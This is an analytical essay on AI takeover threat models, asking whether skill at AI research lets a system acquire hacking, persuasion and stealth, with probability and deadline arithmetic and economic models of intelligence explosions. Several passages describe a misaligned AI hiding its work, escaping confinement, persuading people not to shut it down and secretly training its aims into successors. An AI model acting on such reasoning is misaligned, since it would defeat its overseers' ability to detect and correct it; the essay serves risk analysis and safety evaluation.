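# Skill at AI research as a master capability in AI takeover scenarios

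## Takeover decompositions and what counts as AI research ability

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain control over human affairs and people cannot win it back. In most takeover scenarios the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Analysts who want to know whether a takeover could happen usually list the tasks it would require, such as breaking into computers or recruiting human helpers, and ask whether an AI could do each one. A takeover decomposition is a list of these tasks and the capabilities each one requires.

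Skill at AI research differs from the other skills that could go on a list of what a takeover needs, because an AI that had it could perhaps build any skill it lacked. A master capability is an ability that lets its holder acquire every other ability a takeover needs. The collapse claim holds that once a master capability exists, a task-by-task decomposition is no longer useful. Whether that is right depends partly on what people use decompositions for, and partly on what skill at AI research consists of, which is less obvious than it sounds.

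### What a decomposition is for

The main early example is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom used a list of tasks, which ties ability to outcomes, because he could learn little from a single measure of intelligence. Even if someone could show that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, he argued, nobody would know what it could do. It might be a bundle of special-purpose programs that solve IQ-test questions and do little else.

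Analysts use that tie to estimate risk. If a takeover requires several skills together, it can be no more likely than the least likely of them, and it may be far less likely. Suppose it requires four skills, and a given AI has a one-in-ten chance of having each. If the chances are independent, the probability that the AI has all four is one in ten thousand. If the first skill is a master capability, so that having it guarantees the other three, the probability is one in ten. Treating linked skills as independent can therefore make an estimate too low by a factor of a thousand.

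Decompositions also guide the choice of tests. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything the actor can use to get there, including expertise, money, materials and access. AI may add some of the missing rungs, so a useful test measures which rungs a model adds and which remain missing. Musheno's biological examples show why it helps to test rungs separately. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage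 procedure. A single score for "biology" would have hidden this difference between writing a protocol and carrying it out.

Testing skills one at a time can underestimate a system that doesn't excel at everything on the list. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that several moderate abilities may produce effective action when a workflow combines them, and that a narrow ability can matter a great deal if it operates through a powerful interface.

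The other main use is to find places to intervene. If a pathway runs through the purchase of synthetic DNA, governments can require suppliers to screen orders. Developers can also argue that a system is safe because it lacks something the pathway needs. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example of such an argument for an AI that contributes code in a setting with a robot. The argument is that the AI would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic awareness of its own situation to cause unacceptable harm by scheming (secretly working against its overseers), and that it cannot do so because it lacks this combination. The example also includes two further safeguards, oversight that catches bad code and physical controls on the robot. It lists one possible flaw in the argument, which is that an AI without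 situational awareness might still do harm.

The collapse claim matters most for arguments of this kind, because "the model lacks stealth" describes the model only at a particular time. If the model could acquire stealth by doing AI research, the developer would also have to show that the model has not done so and could not do so unnoticed.

### Bostrom's six tasks and some later lists

Bostrom's decomposition has six entries, each with a set of skills and a reason why an AI bent on taking over would want them.

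| Task | Skills involved | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving cognition, methods by which groups reach knowledge | Raise the system's own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people and societies, rhetoric, persuasion | Recruit human support, talk gatekeepers into releasing a confined AI, sway states and organisations |
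| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Seize computing power, escape confinement, steal money, hijack infrastructure or military robots |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technology, such as biotechnology, and planning its development | Build military force and surveillance, automate the settlement of space |
| Economic productivity | Whatever skills make intellectual work pay | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware |

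AI research ability, or skill at the work that produces better AI systems, falls under Bostrom's broader category of intelligence amplification. Bostrom held that a system skilled only at intelligence amplification could use it to gain the other five skills on his list.

Bostrom called a skill a "superpower" only when its holder substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. At most one agent can therefore have a given superpower at a time, and the threshold changes as everyone else's capabilities change. An AI that finds more software flaws than any human team does not have the hacking superpower if defenders run comparable AI systems. Similarly, an AI that matches the best researcher at one company is far below Bostrom's threshold for AI research, because the comparison includes every other laboratory and whatever AI those laboratories use. Arguments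 about AI research as a master capability often use a much lower threshold, and it matters which threshold a given argument requires.

The six tasks enter Bostrom's takeover story at different points, with intelligence amplification early and hacking and persuasion later. Human scientists first build a "seed AI" that can improve itself with their help. The seed AI then overtakes them at AI design, and its intelligence climbs steeply. Next, it secretly plans and gathers resources and, if people have confined it, hacks or talks its way out. It acts openly only when it no longer needs secrecy.

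A decomposition can also state the level of skill each task requires. Bostrom does this with a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which an AI designs novel proteins, orders the matching DNA by email and finds someone to mix the results. Bostrom judged that the design work would take superhuman skill, while finding a gullible helper would take no more than human skill. A specialised system has since done part of that superhuman work without needing general research ability. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures well enough that it helped scientists win the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, as CSIS notes, although predicting a protein's structure is easier than designing one to order.

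All six rows depend on the assumption that skill turns into power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted this in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter. Bostrom suggests that a supercomputer would be to people as a person is to a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant to a mouse, since large increases in brain size before humans appeared had not brought a comparable gain in power.

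A RAND study from 2025 offers a different kind of list. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at this American policy research institute, led a team that looked for ways in which AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. As Vermeer reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team thought nuclear war would almost certainly leave survivors. Engineered pathogens and the mass production of very potent greenhouse gases remained possible routes, though immensely difficult ones. The team named four things the AI would need:

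- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the key physical systems, such as weapons launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade humans to help and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without humans to support it.

The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. AI research is not one of the four, and not all of them are skills. An objective is a motive, and control over chemical plants is a position that an AI might gain by hacking, by persuasion or because somebody handed it over. The RAND list also concerns extinction, and an AI could take over while leaving people alive. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that the hard part is loss of control, after which an AI could cause extinction easily and without hurry. If that is right, a decomposition should cover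 what an AI needs to gain control, and the RAND requirements describe a later, optional stage.

Other recent lists differ on whether to include AI research. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, included "AI development" among the capabilities that could undermine human control, defining it as an AI's capacity to modify itself or to develop other AI systems with greater capabilities. The corresponding table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which is explicitly a selection, has seven entries: agentic capabilities (acting and planning autonomously), deception, theory of mind, situational awareness, oversight evasion, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. The last covers an AI that makes "variants of itself", but AI research has no entry of its own. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026),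 written for a general audience, lists five things AI would still have to get much better at, including long-term planning and resisting shutdown, but not AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) asks policymakers to watch only three capabilities: fully autonomous AI research and development, cyberattack, and expert virology.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. AI research has a place in a list of early warnings but no obvious place in a list of what an AI does during a takeover, because designing a better training run doesn't itself give an AI control of anything, such as a power grid. So a missing entry is weak evidence that an author thinks AI research unimportant. The 2026 report also treats capability as only one of three conditions. The other two are that the AI has a propensity to use its capabilities harmfully and that people deploy it where it has the opportunity.

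### How an AI system is made

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network receives an enormous amount of text and other data and predicts what comes next, piece by piece. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm, rather than an engineer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. A large pretraining run uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is unreliable at carrying out tasks.

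Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. For code, the scorer can be a program that runs the code and checks the result. For a polite answer or a sound business plan, the scorer has to be a person or a second model trained on people's judgements. Much of the work is inventing tasks and building scorers without loopholes, because a model will exploit loopholes that earn points, which researchers call reward hacking.

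Developers evaluate a model alongside training, measuring what it can do and whether it behaves as they want, and they check for dangerous capabilities before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evaluation has become harder because models now often recognise that a prompt is a test.

Between releasing one model and training the next, researchers run experiments. They test an idea, such as a different mixture of training data or a change to the network's design, on a small model because a full-scale test would cost too much. Many ideas fail. Some work at small scale but not at large scale, so researchers fit curves to results at several sizes and extrapolate. These experiments use chips and electricity that the company also needs for its next big training run and its paying customers. A large part of a senior researcher's skill is therefore deciding which experiments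 to run.

AI research ability consists of several skills: having ideas, writing and debugging code that runs across thousands of chips, designing experiments, interpreting ambiguous results and choosing what to try next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites forecasting work that splits AI research into subtasks and collects expert estimates of how far AI could automate each. An AI could be excellent at coding but mediocre at choosing what to try next, and it is not obvious that such a system would have a master capability.

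### Three meanings of "AI improving AI"

People use the phrase "AI improving AI" for three different processes, and a takeover argument can seem stronger than it is when the phrase changes meaning partway through.

**A model can change itself**, as Bostrom's seed AI does. The system that does the work then also gains the new skill. A present-day system would change itself by further training its own weights or by rewriting the software that gives it memory and tools. Rewriting the software is comparatively easy, but training requires access to the weights and a good deal of compute.

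**A model can build a successor.** The skill then ends up in a different system. A misaligned AI that trains a successor faces the same problem its developers did, because the new system may not share its goals. The 2025 safety report's "AI development" entry covers both self-modification and building other systems, though the two carry different risks for the AI doing the work.

**A company's AI workforce can improve the company's next model.** Many copies of a model write code, run experiments and analyse results, while people set the direction and control the chips. This meaning is the closest to ordinary practice at AI companies, and it underlies the usual worry about rapid progress, in which automated research shortens years of work to months or weeks. But the resulting model belongs to the company. For this process to help a takeover, the workforce would have to secretly train its own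 aims into the next model, or the next model would have to turn out misaligned by accident. A company could automate nearly all of its research without any single AI being free to give itself a skill it wanted.

The two candidates for the master capability are AI research ability and fast general learning, which is the ability to pick up new skills from instruction or practice, roughly as a capable new employee does. A fast learner could become persuasive by dealing with people and noticing what worked, without designing a training run. A system could also have one ability without the other. It might be brilliant at designing training runs but slow to learn from its own experience, or it might learn quickly but have no particular talent for building AI.

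## The argument that one ability makes the list of tasks unnecessary

The idea that a machine could build whatever abilities it lacks is much older than Bostrom's list of tasks. The people who developed it were mostly arguing about whether AI would quickly and greatly surpass human intelligence. Turning their reasoning into an argument about takeovers requires extra steps, and those are the easiest steps to doubt.

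### From Good to Bostrom

In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

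By definition, Good's machine already beats everyone at persuasion, strategy and science before it designs its first successor, so it never has to convert one skill into another. Anyone who starts a takeover argument from Good's definition has therefore assumed most of Bostrom's list. Arguing for a master capability is more ambitious, because the starting point is a system that may be good at little besides AI research.

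Yudkowsky's "seed AI", which appears at the start of Bostrom's takeover story, is closer to this because its initial abilities are modest. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's 2001 work. Yudkowsky's later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the return on cognitive reinvestment as the central issue, meaning how much extra ability a mind gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself.

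The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in *The Singularity* (2010). He noted that it relies heavily on the word "intelligence", which may not name any single thing, and replaced the word with two capacities. The first, G, might be programming ability. G amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more G is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. The second, H, is any capacity that people care about. His examples include doing science, creating weapons, being happy and taking over the world.

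Chalmers needed two premises. The first is that G amplifies itself, starting with people, who can create a system with more G than they have. The second is that G and H are correlated, meaning that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. It follows that G and H will grow enormously unless something stops the systems from using their capacities.

Suppose people build a system with δ times their own level of G, where δ is greater than 1. Because G amplifies itself, that system can build one with at least δ times its own level, and after n generations the level is at least δⁿ times the human level. If each generation is 10% better than the last, a hundredfold increase in G takes 49 generations. If a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, it takes 73 generations. The result depends on the gains not shrinking too quickly. Chalmers also considered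 a series in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The total improvement then never exceeds about 21%.

The correlation premise guarantees that some level of G is enough for any given level of H, but it doesn't limit how high that level is or how long a system takes to reach it. Chalmers allowed "soon after" to mean within decades. That is reasonable for asking whether superintelligence will ever exist, but an AI that has to act before its developers notice may have only months.

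He also set aside what he called defeaters, meaning anything that keeps systems from using their capacities, such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. He thought motivational defeaters, which for him included deliberate prevention, were the most likely to stop an explosion. Because his argument assumes that nobody prevents the explosion, it cannot show that an AI would finish before people prevented it.

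Chalmers also argued that G need only be correlated with the capacity to *create* systems that have H, not with H itself. He observed that skill at design probably won't make a designer happy, but it might help the designer build happy systems. This matters for takeovers because an AI that is very bad at talking to people might build one that is very good at it, though the first AI would then need the second one's cooperation.

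Bostrom calls this kind of ability indirect reach. He introduced the term in a chapter of *Superintelligence* that compares three forms of superintelligence: a mind that works faster than a human one, a large group of minds that work well together, and a mind of higher quality. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, explains that each form is directly good at different tasks but could eventually produce the others, so all three have the same indirect reach. Three chapters later, Bostrom applied the idea to skills. He wrote that with enough skill at intelligence amplification, "all other intellectual abilities are within a system's indirect reach", since the system can develop new skills as it needs them.

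This is why he thought an AI with the amplification superpower could gain the other five. In his takeover scenario, the AI would gain them before its secret preparations begin, so it could already hack and persuade by the time it needed to. Bostrom still kept all six rows in his table, and he didn't claim that indirect reach makes the rest of the list useless.

### The argument in five premises

As an argument about takeovers, the reasoning has five premises:

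1. Arrival: an AI system becomes highly skilled at AI research.
2. Compounding: it uses this skill to become, or to build, a still better AI researcher.
3. Conversion: it can use the resulting skill to produce every other skill that a takeover requires and that it lacks.
4. Deadline: it finishes the conversion before anyone intervenes.
5. Skill only: it lacks nothing that a takeover requires except skill.

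If all five are true, the system can take over. Whether it would want to is a separate matter.

Good and Yudkowsky were mainly concerned with compounding, and Chalmers with compounding and conversion. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI hides what it is doing, which adds a reason to think it might meet the deadline. All four give the least attention to the premise that only skill is missing, although a takeover may also require chips, money or control of physical equipment.

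Much of the criticism has been about compounding. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on assumptions about growth that they do not adequately support. But the takeover argument can hold without an intelligence explosion. An AI that is already good enough at research to train a persuasive system can do so without first becoming a better researcher, just as human developers regularly train new skills into models without becoming superhuman. Without compounding, the AI has to start with more research skill and takes longer to convert it into other abilities, so the deadline matters more.

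Compounding could also happen without conversion. Ord points out that several recent models of self-improvement track computational efficiency rather than intelligence. In those models the AI learns to run more copies of itself on the same chips, which he describes as a labour explosion. If a system cannot persuade anyone, a million extra copies of it may not be able to either. Ord regards such models as a lower bound, because the copies could also work on making the system more intelligent. So the models could be right about growth without showing whether the conversion premise is true.

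Critics often complain that takeover decompositions multiply many uncertain steps together and end up with a misleadingly small number. The case for a master capability also depends on several uncertain steps. Someone who gives each of its five steps a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument a probability of about 0.33.

### Sufficient, first, or all that matters

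These premises support only the conclusion that AI research ability is sufficient for a takeover, meaning that a system with this ability can take over regardless of what other skills it starts with.

This argument doesn't show that AI research ability will arrive before the other dangerous skills. A system might become superhuman at hacking while it is still a mediocre researcher. Hacking would then be the immediate danger, even if AI research ability later turned out to be far more powerful. Only evidence about actual systems can settle which skill arrives first.

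The premises also do not show that AI research ability is necessary for takeover. A system could learn persuasion, hacking and strategy in ordinary training, because its developers wanted a useful product. Poor performance on a test of AI research would then be weak evidence about whether the system can take over.

The claim that AI research ability makes the list of tasks unnecessary is stronger than the claim that this ability is sufficient for takeover. It implies that once testers know a system has AI research ability, they learn nothing more about whether it could take over by testing its other skills. This is true if the system is certain to gain the other skills in time through AI research, whatever skills it starts with. If it is only likely to do so, the other tests still matter, because a system that already has five of the six skills has much less left to gain than a system that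 has only one. The tests also matter to anyone who wants to know how a takeover would proceed, or whether it has begun.

### How a master capability changes the arithmetic

A made-up example shows how much these conclusions can differ. Suppose a takeover requires six skills, and a future AI has an independent 0.5 chance of having each one. The probability that it has all six is 0.5 to the sixth power, or about 0.016.

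Suppose there is also a 0.2 chance that the AI has a master capability, and a 0.5 chance that an AI with this capability can use it to gain every skill it lacks in time. The probability of success by this route is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. In the other 0.9 of cases, the AI succeeds only if it already has all six skills, which adds 0.9 × 0.016. The total is about 0.11, roughly seven times the first estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the master capability.

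The effect on safety arguments is larger still. Suppose testers establish that the AI lacks stealth, one of the six skills. In the original calculation, the probability of a takeover falls from 0.016 to zero, because all six skills are required. If the calculation allows for a possible master capability, the probability falls only from 0.11 to 0.10. A developer who argued that the model is safe because it lacks stealth would have ruled out only about an eighth of the risk.

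If the testers instead discover that the AI has the master capability, the probability jumps from 0.11 to 0.51. That result is more informative than most of the others put together, which makes the collapse claim attractive. But if they then test the six skills and find that the AI has all of them, it no longer needs to convert anything, and the probability rises from 0.51 to 1 (assuming that skill is all a takeover requires). The other tests would be worthless only if conversion were certain, rather than having a 0.5 chance of happening.

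A single figure for conversion is also too crude, because an AI that lacks only stealth has a better chance of finishing in time than one that lacks all six skills. A more realistic model would use a different figure for each combination of missing skills, and an analyst would need a decomposition to estimate those figures.

### The deadline

The chance that conversion finishes in time depends on how much of the work faster thinking can shorten. For each missing skill, the condition is:

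research time ÷ speed-up + waiting time < time available

Research time is how long human researchers would take to produce the skill, excluding waiting. The speed-up is how many times faster the AI does that work. Waiting time is the time taken by steps the AI can't speed up, such as laboratory experiments or people's responses. The time available is how long the AI has before somebody intervenes.

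Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each skill needs 24 months of human research, that the AI works ten times faster, and that it has six months.

| Case | Calculation | Total | Within six months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill, no waiting time | 24 ÷ 10 | 2.4 months | Yes |
| One skill, 12 months' waiting | 24 ÷ 10 + 12 | 14.4 months | No |
| One skill, 12 months' waiting, hundredfold speed-up | 24 ÷ 100 + 12 | 12.2 months | No |
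| Five skills in sequence, no waiting time | 5 × (24 ÷ 10) | 12 months | No |

The hundredfold case shows that compounding cannot make every conversion fast. Making the AI ten times faster again saves only about two months, and no speed-up, however large, would bring the total below 12 months. A skill with a long waiting time is therefore a barrier even to an extraordinarily good AI researcher, unless the AI can find a way to acquire the skill without waiting.

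Ord identifies a related limit on self-improvement. He calls the time from one AI system to its improved successor the generation time. If the generation time stays fixed, capability cannot become infinite at a finite date, however large the improvement in each generation.

The last row of the table depends on whether the AI can work on several skills at once. If it has enough chips to run all five projects in parallel, they take 2.4 months. If the projects have to share a small, hidden supply of computing power, they may have to run one after another. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggested another reason for delay. An AI that redesigns its own architecture may have to relearn what it knew, so it would make sense for it to learn only what it needs for self-improvement until the design settles, and the other skills afterwards. The commenter thought that trial and error and outside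 delays could then take long enough for a competing project to catch up.

The time available also depends on how well the AI conceals its work, since attracting attention shortens it. Starting without stealth is difficult because the AI must avoid detection while it is still learning how to.

### Skills that arrive together

Treating skills as independent can be a serious mistake even if no AI ever improves itself, because the same training may make a model better at coding, planning and persuasion at once. How much this happens is an empirical question, but the arithmetic shows why it matters.

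Suppose there is no master capability, and the next round of training has an even chance of going very well or rather badly. If it goes well, the AI has a 0.9 chance of each of the six skills, and if it goes badly, a 0.1 chance. Each skill still has an overall probability of 0.5, but the probability of all six is about 0.27 instead of 0.016. That is more than twice the probability in the earlier example with the master capability.

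An analyst who finds that a decomposition gives too low an estimate shouldn't assume that AI research ability is the explanation. The skills may simply tend to arrive together, which would also make it wrong to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. The two explanations have different consequences for safety. If the skills are merely correlated, an AI confirmed to lack stealth cannot complete a takeover that requires it, so the probability of that takeover is zero, at least until the next round of training. Only a master capability would let the AI acquire the missing skill itself.

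Chalmers's correlation premise covers two cases: G and H might rise together because the same design improvements produce both, or because a system with a lot of G uses it to build H. The difference hardly mattered for his purposes. He warned that abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in artificial systems, but added that the correlation only needs to hold within some type of system that people can build.

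### Other abilities could start the same process

Bostrom gave a reason not to single out AI research when he remarked that a system with superhuman skill at strategizing or persuasion might also end up with all the superpowers. Commenters on *Superintelligence 8* suggested how this could happen. A superhumanly persuasive AI could get human AI researchers to improve it. An AI with ordinary social skills and a lot of money could hire them, and it could get the money by hacking or through business. On this view, several entries in Bostrom's table are master capabilities.

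One reply is that if the AI cannot do the AI research, people must, and they work at human speed. In the example above, each skill would take them the full 24 months, well past the six-month deadline. Human researchers might also notice what they were building. The money route is conspicuous too. When one commenter worried about an AI that traded its way to a large share of the world's wealth, another replied that people would close the stock markets for good before they let a single trader become that dominant.

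The reply works less well for persuasion, because a persuasive AI can extend the deadline. If it convinces people that it is safe, or that they would lose too much by switching it off, it may have years instead of months. If a skill takes a year of waiting to develop, an AI that depends on human researchers but has 30 months could succeed where an AI that is brilliant at AI research but has only six months would fail.

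AI research ability can be enough to start the process even if persuasion or strategic skill is also enough. But if those other abilities can start it too, a single test can't replace the list, because an organisation that measures only AI research ability will miss some of the systems it is worried about. More master capabilities would make a takeover more likely and make it more important to keep testing for several skills.

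### Hanson's doubt about a general skill of improving

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that there is any single skill of making things better. His essay *The Betterness Explosion* (2011) parodies the intelligence explosion. In it, someone discovers the basics of a grand theory of "betterness" and uses it to improve their health, their work habits and the theory itself. After a few rounds, they are so good at business, elections and weapons that they can conquer the world. Hanson observed that people don't worry about this, because they don't expect anyone to find such a theory.

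Hanson thought "intelligence" was a similar kind of word. Calling a machine, a company or a nation intelligent means that it has many useful mental capabilities. Making it broadly smarter therefore means improving many separate things, and there is usually no quick way to do that. He allowed an exception for removing handicaps. Stopping a drug that has left someone barely able to think, for example, can restore many abilities together. Otherwise, he argued, theories that improve many abilities at once are rare.

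*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) makes a similar argument against Bostrom. If intelligence means being good at all the mental tasks people can do, a superintelligence has the six superpowers more or less by definition, but there may be no single quantity that can drive its own growth. If intelligence is a single general quantity, self-reinforcing growth makes sense, but a system with a lot of it might be useless at designing AI. The article accuses Bostrom of switching between these meanings and a third, skill at prediction and planning. It considers the superpowers highly likely only under the first, broad meaning, the same meaning that makes a rapid takeoff highly unlikely.

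The charge of switching meanings does not apply to Chalmers's version, which names one capacity that amplifies itself and another that follows from it. Whether real capacities behave that way is a factual question, and Hanson's doubts are still relevant to it. A commenter on the *Critique* also replied that an AI could improve itself along several dimensions at once, which does not require a single quantity.

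Hanson's objection is strongest against the idea that one breakthrough would raise every ability together. It is weaker against the idea that an AI could work through the list one skill at a time. Developers already use the same broad methods to train a model to write code and to hold a conversation. An AI skilled at research could do the same for persuasion, then for hacking, without a general theory of either. But it would then have five projects to finish instead of one, each with its own waiting time. If Hanson is right about how separate the skills are, the AI may still be able to turn its research skill into the other abilities, but the deadline would be much harder to meet.

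His exception for handicaps could also turn out to be large. If present-day AI systems share some general weakness, such as poor memory over long tasks, an AI doing AI research might improve many skills at once by fixing it, without having found a theory of betterness.

Hanson had put the economic side of his case in an earlier debate with Yudkowsky, where they discussed an imaginary company called UberTool. The company expects to emerge suddenly with costs so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of doing this. Yudkowsky answered that it would have to be working on something comparable to the invention of animal or human brains. He evidently didn't think just any set of improving tools would be enough, so they disagreed partly about whether AI design is one of the rare exceptions.

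Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of a "local" explosion, which Hanson doubts, in which one AI and a small team start with tiny resources and find a big innovation in the AI's design. His scepticism is compatible with rapid progress across the whole world. If progress is widespread, an AI gains much less advantage by turning its skill at AI research into other skills. It could acquire every skill on Bostrom's list and still have none of the superpowers he describes, because everyone else would have better AI too.

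## Whether automated AI research speeds itself up

An AI system that could do everything a leading company's researchers do, but no faster, would gain new skills at about the pace the company's models gain them now. A skill that takes human researchers 24 months to produce would still take 24 months, and testers could learn something in the meantime by checking whether the system had it yet.

A takeover could still happen that way if the AI were patient and its overseers inattentive. But the collapse claim is only plausible if an AI with research ability soon gains every other skill. The main reason to expect this is compounding, where automated research produces better AI, which then does research faster. Economists have recently done much of the work on whether that would happen, which is a question about growth rates.

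### How the loop works

Software improvements feed back into AI research in two ways. A model may need less computing power to run, so the same chips can run more copies of it, or it may become better at research, so each copy gets more done. Either way, the company has more effective research labour and can use it to improve the model again.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, with an error of up to a factor of ten in either direction. Leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate divides the roughly ten trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI can generate each day by the 500,000 or so that models generated on one set of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. It assumes that an AI as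 good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models, which may be optimistic.

Feedback of this kind is common. For example, better chips have long helped engineers design better chips. Automated AI research differs because the researchers are themselves the product being improved. In most other fields people do the research, and their number doesn't double when the product becomes twice as good.

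Chips also matter, but a new generation takes years to design and manufacture, whereas a company can start using an improved model almost at once. Most of the debate is therefore about a software intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of AI progress driven by automated software research, without more or better chips.

### When growth speeds up

Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for effective research labour. The usual model, which the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 for innovation in general, is:

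rate of improvement in A = E^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, because some of them try the same things. The exponent β (beta) accounts for improvements becoming harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ ÷ A^β. If β is 1 and the workforce stays constant, making the software twice as good halves its percentage growth rate.

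Once AI does all the research, the workforce grows as software improves. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Replacing E with A and ignoring a constant gives a growth rate of A^(λ − β). The growth rate therefore rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Chan and colleagues call the ratio r = λ ÷ β the returns to research effort.

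The table shows what different values of r imply if β is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues use this figure for the recent doubling time of training efficiency.

| r | First doubling | Ninth doubling | Time for all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | About 24 months | About 9 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | About 3.4 years |
| 1.39 | 4.5 months | About 2 weeks | About 17 months |

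When r is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the work. When r is exactly 1, software keeps doubling at the same interval, and when r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which gives different numbers but passes 1 at the same point.)

Full automation is therefore not enough to produce an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion may not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if another input to the research runs short.

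### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, shown in the last row of the table. With these values, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. This assumes that AI research is fully automated at the start, that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears.

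The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it assumes that research starts at today's pace even after millions of automated researchers replace thousands of human ones. If the replacement sped up research immediately, the tenfold pace would arrive sooner.

The data are weak, however. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate "rests on data and assumptions that are shakier than most people realize". Their 90% intervals run from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and from 0.38 to 2.71 for the third subfield, so only the interval for language models excludes a loop that fizzles out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other published estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess and a range of 1 to 4 from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

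The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. λ is meant to represent duplicated effort, and both Ord and Tadepalli cap it at 1. The ratio r may be more reliable than either exponent alone, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between the two exponents. If λ is 1 and β is lowered to keep r the same, progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 23 months instead of 17.

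Some of the problems bias the estimates in a known direction. Computing power grew rapidly during the years they cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have been possible only because of bigger computers. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at large scale but fairly small ones at small scale. If computing power stopped growing, r would probably be lower than the historical data suggest. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and they treat a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. If no number of ordinary researchers can replace a genius, improvements in ability are worth more than the model implies.

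In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth will be rapid, partly because good ideas become harder to find. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has indeed taken far more research labour over time. But β already accounts for this effect. The evidence from other fields shows that β is above zero, whereas stopping a software intelligence explosion requires β to be greater than λ. Thorstad's stronger argument is that a claim this extraordinary needs very good evidence. An estimated r of 1.2, with an interval reaching well below 1, does not meet that standard.

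He also observes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess. Ord's discussion of chess ratings weakens this point. The standard rating is a logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially therefore depends on the scale, and Ord doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is right.

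### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company suddenly had a million automated researchers but only as many chips as before, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments. The effect on progress depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments.

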